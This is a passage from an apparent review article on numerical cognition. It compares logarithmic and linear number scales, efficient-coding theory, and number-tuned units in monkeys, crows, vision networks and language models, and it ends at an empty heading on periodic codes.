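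Reaction times can separate the logarithmic and linear accounts better than choices can. In *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, Park and Starns (2015) analysed data from 110 students who judged which of two arrays had more dots, using a diffusion model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers a response. On a logarithmic scale, 21 against 18 supplies weaker evidence than 12 against 9, so people should be slower and less accurate on the first pair. On a linear scale, both pairs supply the same average evidence because both differ by three. For the linear scale, Park and Starns assumed that the evidence varies more from trial to trial when the numbers are larger, which produces more errors but faster responses.

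The students were less accurate on the larger pair (76% against 85%) and slightly slower (538 milliseconds against 526). Pairs that differed by two showed the same pattern. This favours the logarithmic account, but the slowing is small and the argument depends on how the extra noise enters the decision. *The Gated Cascade Diffusion Model* describes a task in which people judge whether an array has more or fewer than 50 dots, and cites work that explains the results using a linear scale with growing noise.

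Other tasks have not settled the matter. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, had people judge whether two durations were the same. Curves on a logarithmic axis fitted better in 38 of 45 datasets, but they caution that the better fit does not reveal the internal scale. In *More linear than log?*, children aged three to five placed sets of dots on a line. A linear scale fitted their placements better than a logarithmic one, but the placements did not become more variable for larger numbers, as scalar variability requires. In *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, adults' placements on the line were heavily compressed on the first trial and less so on later ones. A model in which people shift their answers towards the middle of the range when uncertain explained this as well as a logarithmic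 model did.

#### Rats comparing sounds

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of loudness. In *The mechanistic foundation of Weber's law*, Pardo-Vazquez, Castiñeiras-de Saa and colleagues (2019) trained five rats to report which ear received the louder sound. Accuracy depended on the ratio between the two sounds and hardly at all on their overall level, as Weber's law requires. But the rats responded faster when both sounds were louder. Raising the level shrank the whole distribution of reaction times proportionally, and this rescaling accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the distribution's shape between levels.

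A logarithmic code with constant noise does not predict this, because doubling both sound pressures adds the same constant to both logarithms. The difference between them stays the same, so the reaction time should not change.

Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues then worked out which decision processes could produce the rescaling. They considered a broad class of models in which evidence drifts noisily until it hits a bound. Apart from one solution that needed implausible fine-tuning, the models had to meet four conditions:

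- The variance of the evidence grows in proportion to its mean, as it does for randomly timed nerve impulses (a Poisson process).
- The neural response follows a power of the sound's intensity.
- The bound stays constant during the decision.
- The evidence accumulates without leaking away.

Under these conditions, louder sounds increase both the evidence and its noise, so the animal reaches a bound sooner but has the same chance of reaching the correct one. Weber's law should therefore fail if the sounds stop too early, because the animal takes longer to reach a bound with quiet sounds. The researchers tested this with four rats and, as predicted, accuracy fell faster for quieter sounds when the sounds were shortened.

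The fitted exponent was 0.089, so a tenfold increase in sound pressure raises the neural response by only 23%. This compression is strong but not logarithmic, and the noise is neither constant nor proportional to the response. The researchers inferred this mechanism from behaviour, without recording from neurons. They studied loudness, and number may work differently. An equivalent test for number would compare reaction times for pairs of dot arrays with the same ratio, such as 8 against 12 and 16 against 24.

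Weber's law could also arise from the choice process itself. In *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, Penconek (2025) simulated two groups of neurons that compete while receiving the same inhibition. Although the inputs were on a linear scale, the choices approximately followed Weber's law for close comparisons, but not for easy ones. So ratio-dependent choices do not require a compressed scale.

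### The efficient-coding explanation

Efficient coding may explain why the scale is compressed. A brain with a limited number of neurons should use more of them to represent common values than rare ones. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so they should take up more of the scale.

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012) formalized this in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*. Let p(s) be how often the value s occurs, d(s) the density of neurons tuned to values around s, and g(s) their gain, which sets how strongly they fire. Where neurons are denser, their tuning is narrower. The population's precision near s, measured by its Fisher information, is roughly proportional to d(s)²g(s). The smallest difference the population can detect is proportional to one over the square root of the Fisher information.

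To carry as much information as possible about s, the population should maximise

∫ p(s) ln[ d(s)² g(s) ] ds

with a fixed number of neurons, ∫ d(s) ds = N, and a fixed average firing rate, ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R. Adding a little density at s raises the total at a rate of 2p(s)/d(s). At the optimum this rate must be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving neurons from one value to another would help. Density is therefore proportional to frequency, d(s) = N p(s). The same reasoning makes the gain constant.

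A number's place on the internal scale is the count of neurons tuned to values below it, which is the running total of d(s). If frequency is proportional to 1/s, the total is

∫ (1/s) ds = ln s

so the scale is logarithmic. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to 1/p(s), and therefore to s, which is Weber's law. Measured along the internal scale, that difference is the same size everywhere. Efficient coding thus leads to the logarithmic account, with constant noise.

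If frequencies fall as s^−a, with a below 1, the running total is proportional to s^(1−a). A flatter distribution therefore gives a less compressed scale, and if all numbers were equally common (a = 0), the scale would be linear.

*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) compared recorded neurons with the theory for several sensory attributes and found that the neurons transmit most of the information an optimal population would. The theory has limits, though. Fisher information describes fine discriminations, and Ganguli and Simoncelli note that it can mislead when there are few neurons or little time. *Optimal decoding of dynamic stimuli encoded by heterogeneous populations of spiking neurons* (2019) reports that when values fall within a narrow range, the best placement of neurons can shift away from the most common values.

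A logarithmic scale can also be justified without assuming 1/s frequencies. Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, derive one for a system that has to work in environments whose statistics are unknown in advance, and they extend the argument to time and numerosity. A logarithmic scale alone therefore doesn't show that number frequencies produced it.

### The prediction from text

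To apply the theory to language models, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of an integer s fell roughly as s^−0.77. For that distribution, the theory predicts a scale of s^0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. Cacioli measured an exponent of about 0.01 in the models' hidden states.

The scales are measured in just-detectable steps. The growth factor β that AlQuabeh's group used shows the size of the gap, and it equals 10^p for a scale that follows a power p. The table also includes a second objective that Ganguli and Simoncelli analysed, which minimises the average squared size of the smallest detectable difference. Under that objective, this difference is proportional to one over the fourth root of frequency.

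| Frequency of s | Objective | Predicted scale | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| s^−1 | Most information | ln s | 1.0 |
| s^−0.77 | Most information | s^0.23 | 1.7 |
| s^−1 | Smallest squared threshold | s^0.75 | 5.6 |
| s^−0.77 | Smallest squared threshold | s^0.81 | 6.4 |

AlQuabeh's group used principal components and found β values from 0.54 to 1.33, all below the 1.7 that the text exponent predicts. Two methods therefore suggest more compression than the theory implies, and the squared-threshold objective makes the mismatch much larger.

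Cacioli plays down the discrepancy by stating that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives an approximately logarithmic scale, but the derivation does not support a range that wide. An exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, with a β of 3.2, and an exponent of 1.5 gives a scale that levels off towards a ceiling.

Cacioli offers two explanations for the extra compression. Models lack the metabolic limits that restrict precision in brains, and they have to fit numbers into a space they share with everything else they represent. These would have opposite effects, since the first gives the model more room than a brain and the second gives it less. Neither changes the predicted shape of the scale, because in Ganguli and Simoncelli's solution the number of neurons and the firing rate only multiply the whole scale by a constant.

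A more basic problem is that the two exponents describe different things. The theory predicts precision, which depends on both spacing and noise, while Cacioli measured distances between averaged hidden states, which contain no noise. Also, if the states lie along a curve, the straight-line distance between numbers that are far apart is shorter than the distance along the curve, which can make the scale look more compressed than it is.

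The text exponent is also uncertain, because OpenWebText is not the text on which Llama, Mistral and Qwen were trained. Number frequencies also do not follow a smooth curve. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate. If frequency sets precision, a model should represent 100 more precisely than 97, which a single power law cannot capture.

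#### Changing the objective

Ganguli and Simoncelli's general solution covers a family of objectives that average a power of the Fisher information. With an exponent of about 0.07, the measured text frequencies would give an almost exactly logarithmic scale. This objective favours common numbers slightly more than the information objective does. But choosing it after seeing the result explains nothing unless there is an independent reason to think that training a language model optimises it. Models learn to predict the next token, and nobody has derived this part of the theory from that task.

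In people, the amount of noise does seem to depend on the objective. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) had people estimate numerosities in one task and discriminate between them in another. People became less precise as the range of numbers widened. Their imprecision grew less than in proportion to the range's width, and at a different rate in each task. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain this as a trade-off between the reward each task offers and the resources that precision requires. On this view, the brain has no single fixed level of number noise that a model could match.

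#### Frequency itself as the variable

Frequency could also produce a logarithmic scale without any efficient allocation of precision. If frequency falls as s^−0.77, then log frequency is a constant minus 0.77 × ln s, so a model that arranged number tokens purely by log frequency would also arrange them by log magnitude. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states that number embeddings mainly reflect how often the tokens occur in text.

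Cacioli's control with nouns counts against the frequency explanation, because distances between nouns of matched frequency followed meaning and not frequency. However, the rich meanings of nouns could mask an effect of frequency, and numbers may not have such rich meanings. A better control would compare pairs in which the larger number is also the more common one, such as 97 and 100.

Some evidence also goes against a simple link between how often a number appears and how precisely a model represents it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) split numbers into common and rare groups and found no consistent advantage for the common ones in text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. But it inferred frequency from the length of each token's embedding vector, which is only a rough guide.

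### Comparing models trained on different texts

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented corpora and fitted a power law to the counts from each. They took nine base models (models without instruction tuning) trained on those corpora, projected their hidden states for numbers onto a line, and estimated how compressed that line was. Models whose training text had a flatter frequency distribution tended to have less compressed number lines, as efficient coding predicts.

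This is the most direct evidence so far that number frequencies shape the scale, but it is a correlation. Nine models trained on four corpora provide only four frequency distributions. A corpus with more large numbers may also contain more mathematics, code or tables, any of which could change how a model represents numbers. Checking the size of the effect could help. If β measures growth between powers of ten, the theory predicts that it equals 10^(1−a), so a change in a from 1 to 0.77 should raise β from 1 to 1.7.

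Awad and colleagues also found that models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. This links the scale to behaviour across models, but a generally better model might have both a more even scale and more accurate answers.

To test how number frequencies affect the compression, researchers could flatten or steepen them in the training text, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and measure the compression in the resulting models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that this is feasible. For a study of periodic number codes, it trained models on 10 billion tokens of web text with altered numbers. In one condition, it replaced each number with a random draw that kept the overall frequencies.

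### Spread between sentences is not neural noise

Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for scalar variability in the hidden states from the earlier study, which had placed each number in five carrier sentences. At each layer, Cacioli measured how far a number's five states were from their average and plotted the logarithm of this spread against the logarithm of the number. If spread grew in proportion to the number, the slope would be 1.

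The slope was negative in all 48 combinations of three models and 16 layers, so the spread shrank as numbers grew. Cacioli repeated the analysis after removing the average effect of each sentence, and again using only the direction along which the numbers vary most.

| Slope measured in | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | −0.046 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
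| Whole hidden state, sentence effects removed | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.005 |
| Main number direction only | −0.189 | −0.210 | −0.085 |

For the instruction-tuned Llama, these slopes imply that the spread falls by 27% between 1 and 1,000 in the whole hidden state, by 6% once sentence effects are removed, and by 73% along the main number direction. Cacioli gives a probability below 10^−14 that all 48 slopes would be negative by chance. The calculation assumes that the 48 results are independent, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, one model is a tuned version of another, and all the results come from the same numbers and sentences.

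Cacioli concludes that the models have the compressed scale of biological systems but not their noise. However, a slope of 1, where noise grows in proportion to the number, is the wrong benchmark for a logarithmic scale. It would make the smallest detectable difference grow with the square of the number, far faster than Weber's law predicts. On a logarithmic scale, Weber's law requires constant noise, or a slope of 0. With sentence effects removed, the slopes are −0.005 to −0.009, almost exactly what the logarithmic account predicts.

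The spread shrinks substantially along the main number direction. If it acted as noise on a logarithmic scale, the smallest detectable difference in the instruction-tuned Llama would grow as n^0.81. This is close to the n^0.77 that efficient coding predicts from the text frequencies, but the base model gives n^0.92. It is also hard to justify treating the spread as noise.

Cacioli attributes the shrinking spread to context. Common numbers appear in many kinds of sentence, so a model may learn to adjust their hidden states more to the surrounding words. A correlation of about 0.84 between the spread and a number's frequency in text supports this. But frequency falls as numbers grow, so anything that shrinks with magnitude will correlate with frequency, and the correlation alone cannot show whether frequency or magnitude matters.

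Neural noise is variation that remains when the stimulus stays the same. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues tested for it by playing rats identical recordings of a sound on different trials. The rats were no more accurate than with new sounds, so the noise that limited their accuracy was internal. A transformer given the same sentence twice produces essentially the same hidden states, and any randomness in choosing the output word comes after those states are computed.

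The spread that Cacioli measured therefore comes from changing the words before the number, since only those words can affect the number's hidden state in these models. Later layers also receive information about those words, so they could in principle correct for the effect, whereas a brain cannot subtract noise it has no record of. Cacioli acknowledges that the spread is only a proxy for noise and that five sentences are too few to estimate it precisely. The researcher also chose the sentences rather than sampling them from ordinary text.

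The rat study traced Weber's law to the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a bound, not to a limit on energy, though Cacioli cites it to support the suggestion that scalar variability may need the metabolic constraints of a brain. A network can also lose precision at large values without any noise if its units respond to broader ranges there, as units in one language model's counting circuit do.

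Researchers could instead add the missing noise themselves, as random changes of a fixed size to a model's hidden states while it compares numbers. If later layers read magnitude from a logarithmic scale, the errors should depend on the ratio between the numbers. If the errors depended on the digits instead, the model would be comparing numbers some other way.

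## Units tuned to particular numbers in brains and networks

A number scale describes how a whole population of neurons or network units responds, and different kinds of unit can produce the same scale. A number-selective unit responds most to one number and less to numbers further from it. A unit tuned to 4, for example, responds fairly strongly to 3 and 5 and hardly at all to 12. A monotonic unit's response only rises, or only falls, as the number grows. Researchers have found both kinds in animals, vision networks and language models, but the proportions they report depend heavily on how they select the units.

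### Identifying a number-selective neuron

Most of the recordings come from animals doing the matching task that Nieder and Miller gave their monkeys. As in behavioural experiments, number is hard to separate from the features that change with it. For example, if the experimenter shrinks the dots to keep their total area constant, dot size changes with number. Nieder points out that no single display can remove every such cue. Researchers therefore control one feature at a time in separate sets of images and look for neurons that respond to number the same way in every set.

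Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, applied this procedure to an artificial network. Their images contained zero to four dots. One set used dots of a fixed size, and another kept total area, spacing and brightness constant. A third mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles within a triangular outline. They then used a two-way analysis of variance to test whether each unit's responses depended on number, on the image set, or on an interaction between the two, meaning that the effect of number differed between sets. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did. Its preferred number was the one that produced the highest average response.

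A unit whose response falls steadily as the number rises from 0 to 4 can pass this test, with a preferred number of 0, even though it has no peak in the middle of the range. The test also requires finding no effect of the image set, and a small effect is easy to miss with few images. The measured share of number-selective units in a brain or network therefore depends partly on how many images the researchers showed.

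Even careful controls can leave non-numerical cues in place. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, describe a study in which bees appeared to learn to tell numerosities apart in a conventional experiment, but further controls showed that they were relying on continuous features of the images.

### Recordings from monkeys, crows and people

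In Nieder and Miller's monkeys, 37% of the prefrontal neurons were number-selective while the dots were on the screen. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) reviews a later experiment in which monkeys matched the number of flashed dots or sounds to the number of dots in a display. During the delay, 13% of all recorded prefrontal neurons were tuned to number for both dots and sounds. A neuron that prefers both three dots and three sounds cannot be responding to dot area. Recordings from the ventral intraparietal area, a parietal region that also contains number-selective neurons, did not show this agreement between the senses for all four numbers tested.

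Monkeys and crows that have never learned a number task still have neurons tuned to particular numbers. Nasr and Nieder put the share of these neurons at around 10%. In crows, they are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the endbrain that researchers treat as the counterpart of the primate prefrontal cortex. Bird and primate brains differ greatly in anatomy, so Nieder and others think that number-selective neurons may have evolved separately in the two groups.

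Human recordings come from patients who have electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. Kutter and colleagues reported in 2018 that single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, are tuned to the number of dots. In 2023 they reported that tuning was sharper for numbers up to about 4 than for larger ones, and that the neurons' behaviour changed around that boundary. This supports the view that subitizing has its own mechanism.

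Number-selective neurons can also come to respond to symbols. Nieder describes monkeys that learned to associate each number of dots with an arbitrary shape, such as three dots with the numeral 3. Some prefrontal neurons then responded equally well to the dots and the shape. He argues that tuned neurons make this learning easier, because a neuron that already prefers 3 only has to be linked to the new shape. Monotonic neurons lack this advantage because the shapes of numerals do not form a scale.

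### Monotonic neurons and how they can produce a peak

Monkeys also have neurons whose firing rises or falls steadily with the number of dots. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, point to examples in the lateral intraparietal area, which is also in the parietal cortex. Researchers call this summation coding, since a unit that adds up signals from all the items would respond this way.

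Nieder suggests that the animal's task determines which code appears. In one experiment he reviews, monkeys felt or heard a vibration and judged whether a second one had a higher or lower frequency. Many neurons in a frontal region steadily increased or decreased their firing as the remembered frequency rose. Picking the larger of two amounts requires only a signal that grows with the amount, but matching exactly three items requires telling 3 apart from both 2 and 4, which suits tuned neurons better. Monkeys that matched striped patterns by the fineness of the stripes, a continuous quantity, also had tuned neurons, so the difference probably doesn't arise because vibration is continuous and number is discrete.

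This explanation predicts that monkeys trained to pick the larger of two sets should have monotonic number neurons. When Nieder proposed this explanation, nobody had recorded neurons in monkeys doing both tasks with the same quantity. The explanation fits the tuned neurons of untrained monkeys less well, since no task had required those animals to identify exact numbers.

A brain or network could also use both codes, because monotonic units can combine into a peaked one. Let s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that one unit responds to n items with s(n − 2.5) and another with s(n − 3.5), and that a third unit takes the difference:

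r(n) = s(n − 2.5) − s(n − 3.5)

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the earlier-rising unit | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Response of the later-rising unit | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Difference, as a share of its peak | 43% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 43% | 19% |

Both inputs only rise, but their difference peaks at 3 because they level off. If they rose along straight lines, their difference would also be a straight line. A peaked neuron therefore does not show that the brain used peaked units at every earlier stage. Zorzi and Testolin also cite simulations in which a pool of monotonic neurons looks number-selective as a group.

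### Number units in vision networks

In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network to reconstruct images of up to 32 white rectangles, without any information about how many there were. Units in its deepest layer came to respond monotonically to number. According to Zorzi and Testolin, these units added up the activity of many small local detectors and used a signal for total area to correct for the size of the items.

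Zorzi and Testolin examined a similar network before and after it learned to reconstruct images. A regression, which detects only monotonic units (those whose responses rise or fall steadily with number), picked out 23 units before learning and 62 after. In the same layer, an analysis of variance like the one used for neurons picked out 108 units before learning and 135 after, and their average tuning curves resembled those of neurons in the monkey parietal cortex. The same layer therefore appeared to use one code or the other depending on the test. The analysis of variance can also count monotonic units as tuned to a particular number, because a unit that prefers the smallest or largest number tested is in effect monotonic over that range.

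Learning had a larger effect on how robust the network's number signal was. Zorzi and Testolin trained a simple output layer to pick the larger of two sets that differed by a ratio of 1 to 2. Before the network had learned to reconstruct images, this layer was right 99% of the time when total area and item size pointed to the correct answer, but 65% of the time when they pointed to the wrong answer. After learning, the figures were 97% and 96%.

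Monotonic units can support human-like precision on their own. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct images of 1 to 50 squares while limiting how much information each network could keep about an image. In the network with the loosest limit, most of the 256 units in the compressed layer changed their activity across the full range of numbers, a pattern called summation coding. A simple read-out from this layer had a Weber fraction of 0.11, slightly better than that of most adults. With the tightest limit, the Weber fraction was 0.39 and the read-out failed on images with very small items. When comparing pairs of dot arrays, networks with intermediate limits relied on number about as much as adults do.

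*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) sorts 512 units of a robot's network into 28.1% whose activity rises with number, 27.3% whose activity falls, and 44.5% with no significant selectivity. It also presents three example units that peak at 2, 5 and 8 respectively. Because the sorting has no category for units that peak in the middle of the range, some of them may be counted as unselective.

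#### Networks that never learned about number

The best-known networks in this field were trained to recognise objects in photographs. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder showed one such network arrays of 1 to 30 dots and reported that 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) in its final convolutional layer were number-selective. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image.) In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in untrained networks with random connections. These results suggested that the layered design of a visual system is enough, or almost enough, to produce number-selective units.

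Nasr and Nieder then tested the 2019 network for units that prefer zero. When the network was shown images of zero to four dots, 3,939 units (10.47%) were number-selective, and 20% of these responded most to an empty image. These zero-preferring units responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three, as if an empty set were the smallest number on a scale. A similar share of number neurons in monkeys and crows prefer zero.

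However, a unit that prefers zero can only respond less as the number grows, so its tuning curve cannot distinguish it from a monotonic unit. Researchers also cannot apply the usual controls to zero, because an empty image has no dot area to hold constant. The weaker response to two dots than to one is better evidence, since the controls apply to those images.

Before training, 16.91% of the same network's units were number-selective, a larger share than after training. Their preferred numbers clustered at the ends of the range, which suggests that many were monotonic. Their responses also varied much more than those of the trained units. Nasr and Nieder regard the untrained units as an immature version of the trained ones.

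#### The objection to the selection test

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the 2019 result came from using too few test images. The original study used 336 images, seven for each combination of number and image set. When they raised this to 20 per combination, the share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and at 80 per combination it was zero. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units were number-selective by the original test, and that share also fell rapidly with more images. They concluded that the object-recognition network has no number sense.

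The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. If the units' responses were unrelated to number, roughly 1% of them, or about 380 units, should pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance, but 3,601 did. Adding images also makes a real effect of number easier to detect, so it should not remove units that respond to number. But it would remove those that also respond slightly to dot size, density or shape, because more images make these small effects significant. The units probably respond to a mix of number and other image features. The same may be true of many number-selective neurons, which researchers can test on only a limited number of trials.

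Nasr and Nieder's later study used 600 images, or 40 per combination, and still found 10.47%. This only partly answers the objection, because the range of numbers was much narrower and the researchers added random noise to the units' outputs so that responses to the empty image would vary. The noise makes a small effect of the image set harder to detect.

Zhang and Wu also trained the same type of network to name the number of dots. At first 68.4% of its units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination, so units can pass the strict test with many images. But when the dots varied in size by 50% more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, though accuracy stayed high for numbers up to 4. A network can therefore have many number-selective units and still misjudge number in unfamiliar images.

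#### When number and proportion conflict

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found a task that distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. On two other measures, training made little difference to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. By the usual test, 7.7% of the units in its last convolutional layer were number-selective before training and 5.7% after training on photographs. A simple classifier using that layer's output picked the array with more dots 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after.

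The harder task used arrays of black and white dots, and a classifier had to pick the array with the higher proportion of white. In the conflict trials, where that array had fewer white dots, the classifier was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network, which is about chance, and 60.6% with the trained one. Young children also perform near chance when count and proportion conflict, but improve with age.

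Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the whole layer arranges the two quantities. In all 12 network designs they tested, training increased the angle between the directions that carry number and proportion, and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of the two. To test whether these changes matter, they edited the activity of trained networks. Increasing the overlap made both quantities harder to decode. Reducing the angle had little effect on decoding, but it meant that removing one quantity did more damage to the other.

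The conflict task measures how well a classifier can ignore number when judging proportion, so it does not directly test number sense. The geometry also does not predict every result. A network trained on images of random noise reached 72.5% on conflict trials despite heavy overlap, though its accuracy over all trials was only 56.4%. Still, the trained AlexNet did better on conflict trials with a smaller share of number-selective units, so the count of such units is a poor guide to what a network's activity can support.

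#### What number training does to the units

If number-selective units appear without training, learning to count dots might build on them. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, using a network whose four layers represent areas along the visual pathway, ending with the intraparietal sulcus. They trained the network, which had already learned to recognise objects, to name the number of dots in an image, from 1 to 9. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 99.6%, where chance is 11%.

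After training, only 2.9% of the original number units in the last layer still preferred the same number, while 17% preferred another and 80% no longer passed the selection test. Yet the layer as a whole became much better at distinguishing numbers. The average probability that a number-selective unit responded more to its preferred number than to another rose from 0.33 to 0.73, and the tuning curves resembled those recorded in the monkey intraparietal sulcus only after training.

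Units that failed the selection test could still respond to number. After training, 86% of the last layer's units were sensitive both to number and to other features of the image, such as dot size, and the selection test excludes all of these. When Mistry and colleagues used a looser test, which required only that a unit's response change with number, none of the original units in this layer lost their sensitivity, but 86% switched to a different preferred number.

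According to Nieder, training monkeys on number makes their prefrontal neurons more selective but does not replace tuned neurons with monotonic ones. This is compatible with the network result, because a population can keep the same type of code while individual units change their preferred numbers.

### Number units in language models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for number units in 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" with every n from 1 to 40 and recorded individual units in the block that follows attention in each layer. In every model, the best unit's response had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number, measured on numbers that the researchers had not used to select the unit.

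When Wu and colleagues ranked units by their linear correlation with the number, the top units in every model were monotonic. The ranking method made this almost inevitable. A response that rises from 1 to a peak at 20.5 and falls symmetrically to 40 has zero correlation with the number, because the fall cancels the rise. Zorzi and Testolin had described the same limitation of regression in vision networks eight years earlier.

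Wu and colleagues therefore also ranked units by how well a parabola predicted their responses to numbers left out of the fit. They called a unit peaked if the parabola explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did and had its turning point between 5 and 36. By this criterion, every model had hundreds to thousands of peaked units among its well-tuned units. The table shows how many of each model's top 30 units were peaked.

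| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Peaked units in the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 5, 6, 7, 13 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 5, 12 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 4, 8 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Gemma | 9, 27 | 7, 0 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Qwen | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32, 72 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36, 0.64 |

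The parabola is a fairer test than a straight line, but it still favours broad tuning curves over narrow ones. If a unit's tuning curve is a bell centred in the middle of the range with a standard deviation of 8, a parabola explains almost 90% of its variation. With a standard deviation of 2, it explains only about a quarter, and the unit would rank far below a good monotonic one. Units as sharply tuned as the brain's neurons for small numbers could therefore be missing from the top 30, and a model with a zero in the table may still have peaked units that ranked lower.

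However, the model families differ. Peaked units are common near the top of the ranking in Llama, Mistral and Phi and rare in Qwen, while the two Gemma models differ from each other. Size alone cannot explain this, since the largest Llama has the most peaked units in its top 30 and the largest Qwen has none. Instruction tuning does not fully explain it either. The Llama models had it and the Qwen models did not, but the larger Phi model also lacked it and has eight peaked units. Tokenization may contribute, because Qwen splits a number such as 17 into two tokens and Llama 3 does not, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

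#### Digits and number words

A unit that peaks at 17 might respond to the token "17" rather than to the magnitude it stands for. Wu and colleagues checked this by repeating the measurement with number words, such as "seventeen", and correlating each peaked unit's two tuning curves. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B, which peaks near 18, had almost the same curve for digits and words (correlation 0.96).

All the peaked units in Llama, Mistral and Phi had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen units in the same models. The evidence for a shared magnitude code is therefore the difference between the two, which is large in Phi and modest in the smaller Mistral model. In most Qwen models, the correlation was below 0.55, so their peaked units seem to depend more on the particular token.

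The closest animal comparison is with the monkeys that learned shapes for numbers, whose prefrontal neurons responded to both the dots and the shape. But those monkeys linked a symbol to a set of objects, while the language models linked one symbol to another. A unit could respond to both "17" and "seventeen" because they appear in similar contexts, without any connection to seventeen things. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs sets of items as well as symbols. The test also used only one carrier sentence, whereas the animal experiments vary the images for each number.

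Peaked units, which respond most to a particular number, are compatible with the compressed number scale. Wu and colleagues derive from efficient coding that the best code for number is monotonic, but their result describes how the whole population maps number onto a scale, not how each unit responds. Ganguli and Simoncelli derived such a scale for a population made up entirely of tuned neurons.

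### Whether tuned units affect judgements

Error trials give some evidence that animals use their tuned neurons. Nieder reports that when monkeys misjudged a number, the neurons had responded less strongly to their preferred numbers during the delay. This links the neurons to the choice but doesn't show that they caused it, because a lapse of attention could both weaken a neuron's response and lead to a mistake.

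Some neurons are tuned to number even in animals that have never been trained to judge it. This suggests that the brain extracts number during ordinary vision, before any task rewards the animal for doing so. It also means that tuning alone does not show what the neurons contribute to behaviour.

Researchers can switch off units in a network and observe the result. Nasr and Nieder took a network built to name objects and trained a classifier to name the number of dots in an image from the activity of the network's number-selective units. Silencing the units that prefer zero made the classifier worse at recognising empty images, while silencing the same number of other units did not. Because the classifier was trained on these units, the experiment shows that they carry distinct information about zero, but not that the network uses this information to recognise objects.

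Mistry and colleagues ran a more direct test, because their network produced its own answers about number. Some units in its last layer had kept their preferred number throughout training. When the researchers disconnected these persistent units from the output, accuracy remained at 99.7%. When they kept only the persistent units, accuracy fell to 25%, which is still above chance. These units made up only about 0.2% of the layer, or some 50 out of 25,000, so removing almost any group that small might have done no harm. The experiment shows that the trained network can do without them, but not whether they helped it learn.

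Wu and colleagues did not silence the number units in language models, and two of their other experiments give reason for caution about the role of such units. When they forced a unit that responded strongly to a particular concept to be active, the model's text got worse but did not bring up the concept. When they looked for units specific to Chinese or English, the results depended on whether they ranked units by activity or by estimated effect on the model's predictions. A unit can therefore be strongly tuned to 18 and still have little influence on how the model compares 18 with 20.

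## Digits, parity and periodic codes

Language models also store numbers in a periodic code, which nobody has found in animal number sense. A periodic code records a number's remainder after division, such as its last digit (the remainder after division by ten) or its parity (whether it is odd or even, the remainder after division by two). A code for the last digit puts 47 next to 57, 67 and 107, whereas a number scale, whether even or compressed, puts it next to 48. Remainders have no obvious use to an animal judging a set of items, since seven pieces of food are no more like seventeen pieces than like eight. Brains do have periodic codes for other things, such as position, which grid cells encode by firing at regular intervals as an animal moves through space.

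### Numbers as angles

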